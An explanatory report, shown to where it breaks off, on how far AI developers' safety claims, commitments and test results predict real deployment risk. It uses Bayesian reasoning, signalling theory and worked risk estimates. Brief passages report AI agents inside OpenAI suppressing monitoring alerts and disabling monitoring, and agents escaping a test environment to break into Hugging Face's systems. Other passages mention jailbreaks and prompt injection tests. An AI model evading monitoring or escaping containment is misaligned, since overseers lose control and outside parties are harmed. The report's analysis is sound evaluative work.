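# Evaluating whether an AI developer's safety claims predict lower deployment risk

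## What developers claim and what deployment risk means

AI developers, the companies that build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish safety missions, policies, descriptions of their filters and test results. A hospital choosing between two chatbots, a regulator with few inspectors and a journalist checking a press release all have to decide how much weight to give these claims. Competing developers often both call themselves careful, so an outsider needs to know whether such claims help predict whose product will do less harm.

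A safety claim is any public statement by a developer that its conduct, design or product makes harm less likely. This includes both a sentence about benefiting humanity and a measured failure rate, which are very different kinds of evidence. Most safety claims concern the developer's orientation, its commitments, the design of its product, or outcomes.

### Four kinds of safety claim

Safety orientation is the priority a developer says it gives to safety, in its mission, its policies or its leaders' statements. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence usually means a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Fortune (2026) took the mission statement from the company's latest filing with the US tax authority and noted that every earlier filing had included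 the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, had spotted the change. In the older version he quotes, OpenAI aimed for AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The deletion worried people, and it may well reflect the company's priorities. But neither wording obliges OpenAI to do anything in particular, and the deletion does not by itself change how ChatGPT answers.

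Safety claims also appear in essays by company leaders. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company's founding idea was to lower the risks of AI by "building the technology carefully and making the right choices along the way".

In a commitment, a developer says what it will do, often under a stated condition. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to "maintain or improve on" a named set of protections for AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters at least as robust as an earlier generation of Anthropic's filters, access controls, and continual testing for ways around the safeguards. Outsiders can compare this commitment with what the company later does.

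Commitments need close reading, though. In the same policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also sets itself public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". The original policy was stricter and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections. It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so any quoted commitment should include the version number.

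The public goals are sometimes easier to check than the commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of having an internal method for finding jailbreaks (techniques that get a system past its safeguards) by January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic marked the goal complete in October. Unlike most safety claims, the goal had both a deadline and a standard to measure against, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

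Design claims describe the product. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with new classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, less capable model answers it instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, and at launch only approved partners could use it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split for Anthropic's November models.

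These conservative design choices give up some usefulness or reach to lower risk. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and for the time being it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model. A developer can also hold a product back altogether. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

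Outcome claims include a measurement. Anthropic gave two in the Fable 5 announcement, and neither is a count of harm. It reported that an outside partner had sent the product harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and that the product complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is a misbehaviour rate, the share of responses or tasks in which a system does something its evaluators count as undesired. It covers only single messages, and an attacker can send many. Anthropic also reported that the safeguards step in during fewer than 5% of sessions. This measures how often they interrupt people, and a low number would be consistent with either good or poor protection.

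A single announcement often mixes all of these kinds of claims. On the Fable 5 launch page, a remark that the company has "prioritized safety" appears a few paragraphs away from a description of a filter and the result of a test. It is a mistake to treat the test result as evidence for the remark, but readers can easily avoid it by assessing each sentence separately.

### How a model reaches its users

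Training produces a model, in effect a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers use human feedback to train their models to refuse certain requests, so some caution is in the weights. But a commercial chatbot includes more than the weights. The developer begins each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Filters check what the user sends and what the model writes back. Slower monitoring programs later search the records for signs of misuse, and the developer can close an account.

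The web page where Anthropic (2026) tracks its policy still includes a plan from October 2024 that shows how such layers fit together. Access controls would adjust the safeguards to the customer, with extra vetting for anyone who needed looser ones. Classifiers would score both the request and the answer, updating the score as the model wrote. A model that is cheap to run would then scan the finished conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, staff would have a procedure for quickly patching newly discovered jailbreaks. The later layers need data, so in June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

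Developers stack layers because each one sometimes fails. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this "defence-in-depth" and lists much the same layers: a safety-trained model, input filters, output filters and monitors. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, whoever runs the model decides whether to add the filters and monitors.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by running code, browsing websites or sending messages, so it needs further safeguards. A developer can confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it from affecting anything outside, or require a person to approve certain steps. Bengio and colleagues point out that a sandboxed agent cannot do some of the jobs people want it for, and that human supervisors tend to trust the machine too much and work too slowly to follow it.

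Deployment risk depends on the deployed product, not the model alone. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the new model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site, and left a fix through training to future models. Another firm that builds an app on the same model writes its own system prompt, which may not include the fix. A test of claude.ai could therefore understate the problem for that app's users, while a test of the model without a system prompt would overstate it for users of claude.ai.

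### Risk, behaviour and harm

Deployment risk is the expected harm from a system in real use. It depends on how much people use the system, how often it fails, how often a failure does harm, and how severe the harm is. The amount of use, or exposure, is easy to overlook because laboratory tests leave it out. Anthropic rated the risk of its new model acting against human intentions as very low, but added that making Fable 5 generally available had opened new pathways to harm. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but general release changed who could use them and for what. Similarly, a widely used product that rarely fails can do more total harm than one that fails often but has few users. The hospital in the opening example will care mostly about the risk per conversation, while the regulator will care mostly about the total.

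A model can also misbehave without causing harm. If a chatbot explains how to break into a certain kind of web server, evaluators would probably mark that as a failure. Whether the answer causes harm depends on whether the person asking intends to attack, has the skill to follow the explanation, could have found it with a search engine, and picks a server whose owner has not yet fixed the flaw. Developers use "uplift" to mean help that malicious people could not have got elsewhere, and an answer can violate a developer's policy without providing any uplift.

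Harm can also follow from answers that look fine. Bengio and colleagues describe users who get help with a harmful task by splitting it into small steps. They also describe a question about weaknesses in a country's defences against biological threats, the answer to which could help a student, an official or an attacker. A low misbehaviour rate would not rule out such harm, because evaluators might not object to any single response.

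Developers sometimes draw the distinction themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely and that the expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low. (A misaligned model has aims or tendencies its developer did not intend.) The second argument is about how much harm known bad behaviour would cause, so checking it requires evidence about safeguards and consequences. More tests of the model's behaviour would supply only part of that evidence.

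### Where the evidence comes from

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release. The one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages and covers topics from weapons-related knowledge to political bias. For most models, the system card is the richest public source, but the developer writes it and can revise it. Two weeks after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic changed the summary's rating of one risk from "low" to "very low" to match the card's main text.

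A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is an example. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy a "voluntary framework", although GovAI notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the idea of safety frameworks.

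A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets evaluators test different systems in the same way. For its June models, Anthropic used a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how often an agent follows malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, an attack called prompt injection.

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail, so the result depends on the attackers as well as the system. Anthropic reported that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's classifiers, in a programme that rewards finding flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on all kinds of requests. It also reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

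In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's claims with access the public lacks. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators using published material and a company survey, so it is a comparison, not an audit.

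### Within a product and between developers

The idea that caution lowers risk can mean two things, and people slide from one to the other without noticing.

A developer's safety claim can mean that a given cautious choice lowers the risk of one product. To test that, an evaluator would compare the product with and without the choice, keeping the model and the users the same. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come close to this comparison for behaviour, since they run the same weights with and without certain safeguards. They are a poor comparison for harm because their users differ: Mythos 5 went to vetted defenders of important software, while Fable 5 was available to anyone.

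It can also mean that a safety orientation distinguishes safer developers from less safe ones. The hospital wants to know this when it chooses a supplier, but it is harder to test because developers differ in much more than their attitude to safety. One may have a more capable model, more users or a riskier line of business. A filter might halve the harmful answers from one company's chatbot, but that company's products could still do more damage than a rival's because they are more capable and more widely used. A developer with no interest in safety might have a clean record because its product is too weak to help a criminal much.

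Amodei's own claim is broader than either of these. He argues that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist, by setting an example that competitors follow. Comparing Anthropic with its competitors cannot settle whether he is right, and could even mislead, because the gap between them would shrink if competitors copied its safeguards as he hopes.

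In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI. They also found a gap in the evidence on how fully developers keep their voluntary commitments.

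## Why a developer's description of itself is weak evidence

A developer's statement that it puts safety first is evidence of low risk only if a more dangerous developer would be less likely to make it. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that the developer is low-risk, meaning that its products will do little harm relative to how much people use them.

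### How far a statement should move a reader

In a hypothetical population of 200 developers, half are low-risk and half are high-risk, so a reader who knows nothing else about a developer should give it a 50% chance of being low-risk. If 98 of the low-risk developers and 90 of the high-risk ones say "safety first", then 98 of the 188 who say it are low-risk, and hearing the slogan raises the probability only to about 52%.

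Suppose instead that the reader sees a developer do something expensive that 60 of the low-risk developers do but only 20 of the high-risk ones do. Of those 80 developers, 60 are low-risk, so the probability that this developer is low-risk rises to 75%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers and works from any starting point:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The slogan has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and the expensive act has a ratio of 0.60/0.20, or 3. A more suspicious reader who starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) ends at about 21% after the slogan and 43% after the act. The percentages are made up, and nobody could measure the real ones without already knowing which developers are low-risk. All 98 low-risk developers that use the slogan in the example may be sincere, but the slogan is still nearly useless as evidence because 90% of the other developers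 use it too.

Leaving out "safety first" would be stronger evidence about a developer's risk than including it. Of the 12 developers that don't say it, 2 are low-risk and 10 are high-risk, so a developer that leaves it out has about a 17% chance of being low-risk. This is one reason people noticed when OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement, although the word's presence had been weak evidence.

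Repeating the slogan adds almost no evidence, because a developer that has said it once will say it again whatever its products are like. The later statements therefore have a ratio of almost exactly 1, and a reader who heard the slogan ten times would be wrong to apply the first statement's ratio ten times and reach 70%.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, does not bind the sender and cannot be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a sender knows a fact that a receiver does not, and the receiver acts on the sender's message. The paper shows that the message becomes vaguer as the two parties' interests diverge, and that beyond a certain point it carries no information.

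In their worked example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to act on the true number, while the sender always wants the receiver to act on a somewhat higher one. If the sender wants it higher by 0.1, a credible message can convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. The sender would be tempted to exaggerate in a more precise message, and the receiver knows this. If the sender wants it higher by 0.25 or more, the receiver should ignore the message.

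A developer selling a chatbot often wants customers to think the product is as safe as possible, whatever the truth is. But the developer's and customers' interests sometimes overlap. A developer that warns a hospital not to use its chatbot to calculate doses gives up some sales and may avoid a disaster that would hurt both of them, so the hospital has good reason to believe the warning.

Michael Spence described an alternative to relying on self-description in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's simplest case, one group of workers is worth a wage of 1 and another a wage of 2, and each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. If employers pay the higher wage to anyone with at least 1.5 units, qualifying raises a worker's wage by 1 but costs the less productive workers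 1.5 and the more productive workers 0.75, so only the more productive workers get the education. Employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart, even if it teaches nothing useful.

A sacrifice by a developer is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe developer would find it harder to make. Opening internal records to a demanding outsider meets this test fairly well, because a developer with something to hide risks much more than one with clean records. Delaying a launch is weaker evidence, because every developer loses revenue by it and one with dangerous models may have more reason to delay. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause general release of new advanced models surely cost it revenue, but one would expect the same decision from an unusually careful company and from one whose safeguards were no longer adequate for its models.

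### Everyone makes the same promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, paying outsiders who find flaws and reporting publicly on safety. Since all 16 companies made essentially the same promises, a customer could not use a signature to choose among them.

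In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' own wording, and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each one. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

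OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is consistent with the individual scores they report.

Signing early was somewhat informative. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That group also included most of the largest developers, which have more staff to write such documents, so the signing date itself may not explain the difference.

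The scores measure disclosure, and nothing in the method connects them with how much harm a company's products do. A company that kept a promise without disclosing it scored zero, though there can be good reasons not to disclose how model weights are guarded. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make no such products passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

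### The speaker profits, and chooses what to publish

A reputation for safety helps a developer win cautious customers, recruit staff and fend off regulation, and these motives also affect which facts it publishes. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies. They found that all 16 reported what their models can do, and they point out that the market rewards companies for this. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. OpenAI had the highest score but received no credit for reporting its models' limitations.

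True test results can be almost worthless as evidence when the developer chooses which ones to publish. For example, a high-risk developer's model might have a 50% chance of passing any given safety test, and a low-risk developer's model a 90% chance. If each developer runs ten tests and publishes three passes, the low-risk developer will almost always have enough passes to publish, and the high-risk developer will about 95% of the time. A reader who was 50% confident that a developer was low-risk should therefore be only about 51% confident after seeing three published passes.

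Omissions are harder to spot than false statements, but comparing successive documents sometimes reveals them. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes one in Anthropic's reports. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so well on a biology test that the test could no longer rule out dangerous ability. Anthropic did not repeat or acknowledge this warning in its report on the Claude 4 models, and simply stated that they were below the threshold.

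### Developers set their own tests and pass marks

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. They then argue from the results that the model is not too dangerous to release. Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by 2025 was that they usually gave scores without explaining why those scores indicated safety.

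OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did well on one that OpenAI described as close to saturation, meaning that it was becoming too easy to be informative, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and did not say what result would have changed this conclusion. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. For one set of three cyberattack exercises, Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than an earlier model, which had already completed two of them.

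How a developer runs a test can matter as much as which test it picks. A model may score badly because it lacks a tool, gives up early or formats its answer wrongly, all of which a determined user can fix. Researchers call the work of getting a model's best performance out of it elicitation, and Stein-Perlman collected some striking failures:

- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation, and on one set the success rate went from 5% to 100%.
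- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
- On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one of its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had previously got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable.

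All three errors made the models look less capable than they were, which helps a company that wants to release them. But Stein-Perlman describes the examples as cherry-picked, so they cannot establish how common the problem was. Stein-Perlman also accepts that Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, even though Meta's tests were far too weak to show it. One commenter on the post defended high pass marks, arguing that test questions do not require the long memory and continuous learning that real projects do, so a good score may exaggerate what a model can do for an attacker.

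Anthropic has since conceded part of the criticism. When it explained its rewritten policy in February 2026, it said its capability thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but it did not think the tests made a strong case for high risk either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

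### Promises can change

The rewritten policy also dropped the pledge to pause, the best-known safety promise in the industry. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The institute's reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Readers may want to discount that verdict because, as Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its seven reviewers share that concern. Anthropic's changes are easy to confirm, since it publishes its old policies alongside the new ones.

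A promise to pause is weak evidence of low risk because a developer gives up little until the condition for pausing is met. In 2023 that was some way off. Anthropic says that it chose to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, where one company might have been unable to put the old safeguards in place. The pledge was therefore never tested in the situation it was written for. A high-risk developer could have made the same pledge in 2023 and abandoned it in 2026 with little consequence beyond some bad press.

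Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse, which it switched on for the relevant models in May 2025. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original. Anthropic says it also considered keeping the pledge but defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, and rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Retreating from the pledge openly was at least better for outsiders than quietly making it meaningless.

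The commitments that replaced the pledge are harder to use as evidence. In the new policy, Anthropic commits to following its own recommendations for the whole industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. To check this, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic's rivals were doing and how confident Anthropic was about it. Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" making its published safety goals less ambitious merely because it cannot meet them, which leaves it plenty of room to weaken them.

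A customer signing a three-year contract should give little weight to a commitment that the developer can rewrite before the contract ends. The developer won't necessarily behave worse than it promised. Anthropic, for example, paused in November, nine months after it gave up its pledge to pause.

### The case for listening to developers

Developers know things that nobody else does because they hold the records of conversations, the internal tests and the history of how they trained each model. An outsider who ignored everything they published would discard most of the available evidence.

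Developers also publish some information that is against their interest. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because no company would invent that to attract customers, a reader can be fairly confident that it happened, and much more confident than in a claim that monitoring works well. It is less clear whether the disclosure should improve the reader's opinion of OpenAI, because a company might publish bad news out of candour or because it expects the news to come out anyway.

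Detailed claims give critics something to check. Stein-Perlman could fault the three companies' reasoning only because they had published their scores. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when sellers can prove how good their product is, buyers should assume the worst of those who stay silent. The best sellers disclose to set themselves apart, then the next best disclose to avoid being lumped with the rest, and so on. The argument assumes that disclosure has little downside and that buyers know what information the seller has. Neither assumption holds completely for AI, because publishing some details would help attackers, and customers often do not know which tests a developer ran. Still, the argument helps counter the habit of judging developers more harshly when they publish more.

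False claims can also be expensive, because American states have laws against deceiving consumers. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that the bipartisan group sued separately so that each state could use its own consumer fraud law. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

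No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The Associated Press noted that all the allegations might concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a teen version with stronger protections. The states say the current version may be no less dangerous.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, bears more directly on self-description because it concerns particular statements. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it closely monitored its experimental models and tested them in secure, closed environments. In July, AI agents running on these models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California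 alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, had broken its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. California's allegations are also untested. If they are right, they weaken the argument that developers know their own systems best, because Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

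Whether the law deters false claims depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, partly for fraudulent misrepresentation, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted one misleading web page as one violation, the maximum would be $10,000, which is trivial for a large company. If it counted each of a million users who relied on the page, the maximum would be $10 billion. In August, Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young users of its social media platforms, which suggests that sums that large are realistic.

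Lawsuits are a biased measure of dishonesty, though. Attorneys general are politicians who can gain from suing an unpopular company. They also have more reason to sue the biggest one, and they say that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. They might never sue a smaller developer that made the same statements.

### What makes a claim worth more

The law has the least effect on the vaguest claims. American courts generally treat broad boasts as puffery that no reasonable customer would rely on, so a developer can say it cares deeply about safety with little legal risk. California can build a case on statements about monitoring and closed test environments because they describe something that either happened or did not. A specific claim is therefore more informative, both because it tells the reader what to expect and because developers have a legal reason not to make it if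 it is false.

Even a specific claim needs outsiders who can check it. Anthropic announced that it had met its goal for finding jailbreaks, but that claim would deserve more weight if the outsiders Anthropic paid had confirmed it. State AI safety laws now require large developers to publish some of the relevant documents, and METR has begun reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, so outsiders read more of these claims than they did in 2023.

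Spending money makes a developer's safety claim more credible when it would cost more if the claim were false. Offering a refund or a contractual penalty for each safety failure would meet this condition, because a developer that expects few failures expects to pay little. A large donation to safety research would be weaker evidence, because a rich and reckless developer could also afford one.

Choosing which results to publish before running the tests is the easiest improvement and probably the most neglected. If the two developers who each ran ten tests had to name three in advance and publish those results whatever they were, the low-risk developer would pass all three 73% of the time and the high-risk developer 12.5% of the time. Three passes would then raise a reader's probability that a developer is low-risk from 50% to 85%, compared with 51% when the developer picks the three passes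 afterwards. The models and tests are the same in both cases, but the developer can no longer choose what to publish after seeing the results.

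## Restating a claim as a prediction that can fail

No evidence could contradict the claim "our model is built to be safe". If the model later helps someone commit fraud, the developer can reply that it did its best and that no product is perfect. To test the claim, an outsider has to restate it as a prediction specific enough that people who disagree about the developer can still agree on whether it came true.

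Developers rarely state their safety claims as predictions that can fail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under one item, developers should say what evidence would have shown their conclusion to be wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard, and found that none specified such evidence concretely. The developers could not have followed the standard, because it came out after their reports, but those reports were among the most detailed then available.

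### Building the prediction

A testable prediction specifies the product and version, the harm, the unit of exposure, the comparator, the time window, the measurement method, and the result that would count against the claim. Suppose an invented company, Alder, says its new chatbot, Alder 5, is built to be safe.

"Alder 5" could mean the weights, the free app, the paid app or the service that other firms build on, and each may have different filters. Alder may also change the app without changing its name. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends recording the access date, the settings and the exact system prompt. The prediction here covers the free app. If Alder changes the filters during the test, the evaluator should separately report results from before and after the change.

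A claim that a product is "safe" could cover anything from fraud to bomb-making, and the product may do well on one and badly on the other. An outside evaluator worried about fraud would ideally measure the money people lose to scams that Alder 5 helped with, but victims rarely know what software a scammer used. The prediction therefore has to be about something the evaluator can see, such as the app writing a message meant to trick someone out of money or a password. The share of conversations in which this happens is a misbehaviour rate and doesn't measure losses.

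The choice of unit can change the measured rate. Anthropic reported that its older model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters because responses are what users receive. For Alder 5, the conversation is a sensible unit because a scammer may need several messages to get a usable result.

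The prediction can compare the new model with the previous version, Alder 4, over the same period after each launch. That period should probably exclude the first week, when journalists and hobbyists try to break a new product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) checked their preregistered forecasts for one ChatGPT model against data from days 7 to 21 after its release.

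To measure the rate, the evaluator can draw conversations at random and have an AI grader score them under fixed instructions. People who do not know which version they are reading should check a sample of the grader's decisions. The evaluator should publish both the number of failures and the number of conversations. Kaur looked through nine safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result with exact figures for both.

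The full prediction now reads:

> From day 8 to day 35 after launch, the free Alder 5 app will write fraudulent messages in a smaller share of conversations than the free Alder 4 app did in the same period after its own launch. A fixed AI grader, with blind human checks, will score 120,000 randomly chosen conversations from each version. The claim fails unless Alder 5's rate is lower and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

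If Alder 4 fails in 40 of every 100,000 conversations and Alder 5 has halved that rate, Alder 5 will pass about 80% of the time. If the rate hasn't changed, it will pass by luck about 2.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 32. For a reader who starts out 50% confident in a halving rather than no change, a pass would raise that confidence to 97% and a fail would lower it to 17%. The slogan in the earlier example moved the reader only from 50% to 52%.

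### From misbehaviour to total harm

Alder 5 could pass this test and still do more harm than Alder 4, because the misbehaviour rate is only one factor in deployment risk:

deployment risk = the sum, over all kinds of harm, of (exposure × misbehaviour rate × chance that misbehaviour does harm × severity)

The table uses invented numbers and covers only fraud. Alder 5 has half the misbehaviour rate of Alder 4 in every column, but the columns differ in how many people use Alder 5 and how convincing its messages are.

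| | Alder 4 | Alder 5, more use | Alder 5, more capable | Alder 5, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 100 million | 250 million | 100 million | 250 million |
| Fraudulent messages per 100,000 conversations | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that a message succeeds | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Average loss | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total loss a month | $800,000 | $1 million | $1.2 million | $3 million |
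| Loss per 1,000 conversations | $8 | $4 | $12 | $12 |

Halving the misbehaviour rate lowers the total loss only if the product of the other three factors less than doubles. If use grows to 2.5 times its earlier level and the other two factors stay the same, the loss per conversation halves but the total loss rises by a quarter, so a customer and a regulator could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same product. When the model becomes more capable, both losses rise.

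The factors can also affect one another. A filter that catches only clumsy requests might halve the number of fraudulent messages but not stop the most skilled scammers. The average remaining message would then do more damage, and total harm would fall by less than half.

Most safety tests measure just one of the four factors. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, while only 36 distinguished levels of severity. They also tested how current chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers attributed 59% of use to ChatGPT and 3% to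 Claude. The burden is an index for setting priorities, not a count of teenagers harmed.

Exposure also differs between kinds of harm. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 81% of test requests for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism, but requests for sexual content were much more common in a public collection of real conversations. Yu and colleagues weighted the results by how common each kind was and estimated about 1,150 unrefused requests for sexual content per 100,000, compared with 120 for violence or extremism.

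The last two factors are often guesses. Yu and colleagues estimated the annual copyright liability of a platform with 1,000 daily users running GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They multiplied:

- 3.65 million queries a year
- a 1% share of queries that use a known jailbreak
- a 0.6% failure rate on such queries
- a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit
- a typical award of $31,591

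The estimate is on the order of $10,000 a year. It uses the figure for all jailbreaks because no figure was available for the share that concern copyright. An award near the top of the historical range, $2.9 million, would make the estimate about 90 times larger. The estimate is too rough to rank two similar products, but it shows which missing number matters most.

To add up different kinds of harm, such as stolen money and suicide, an evaluator also has to choose a common scale, because measurement can't determine one. An evaluator who would rather not choose can report each kind separately.

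### What to compare the product with

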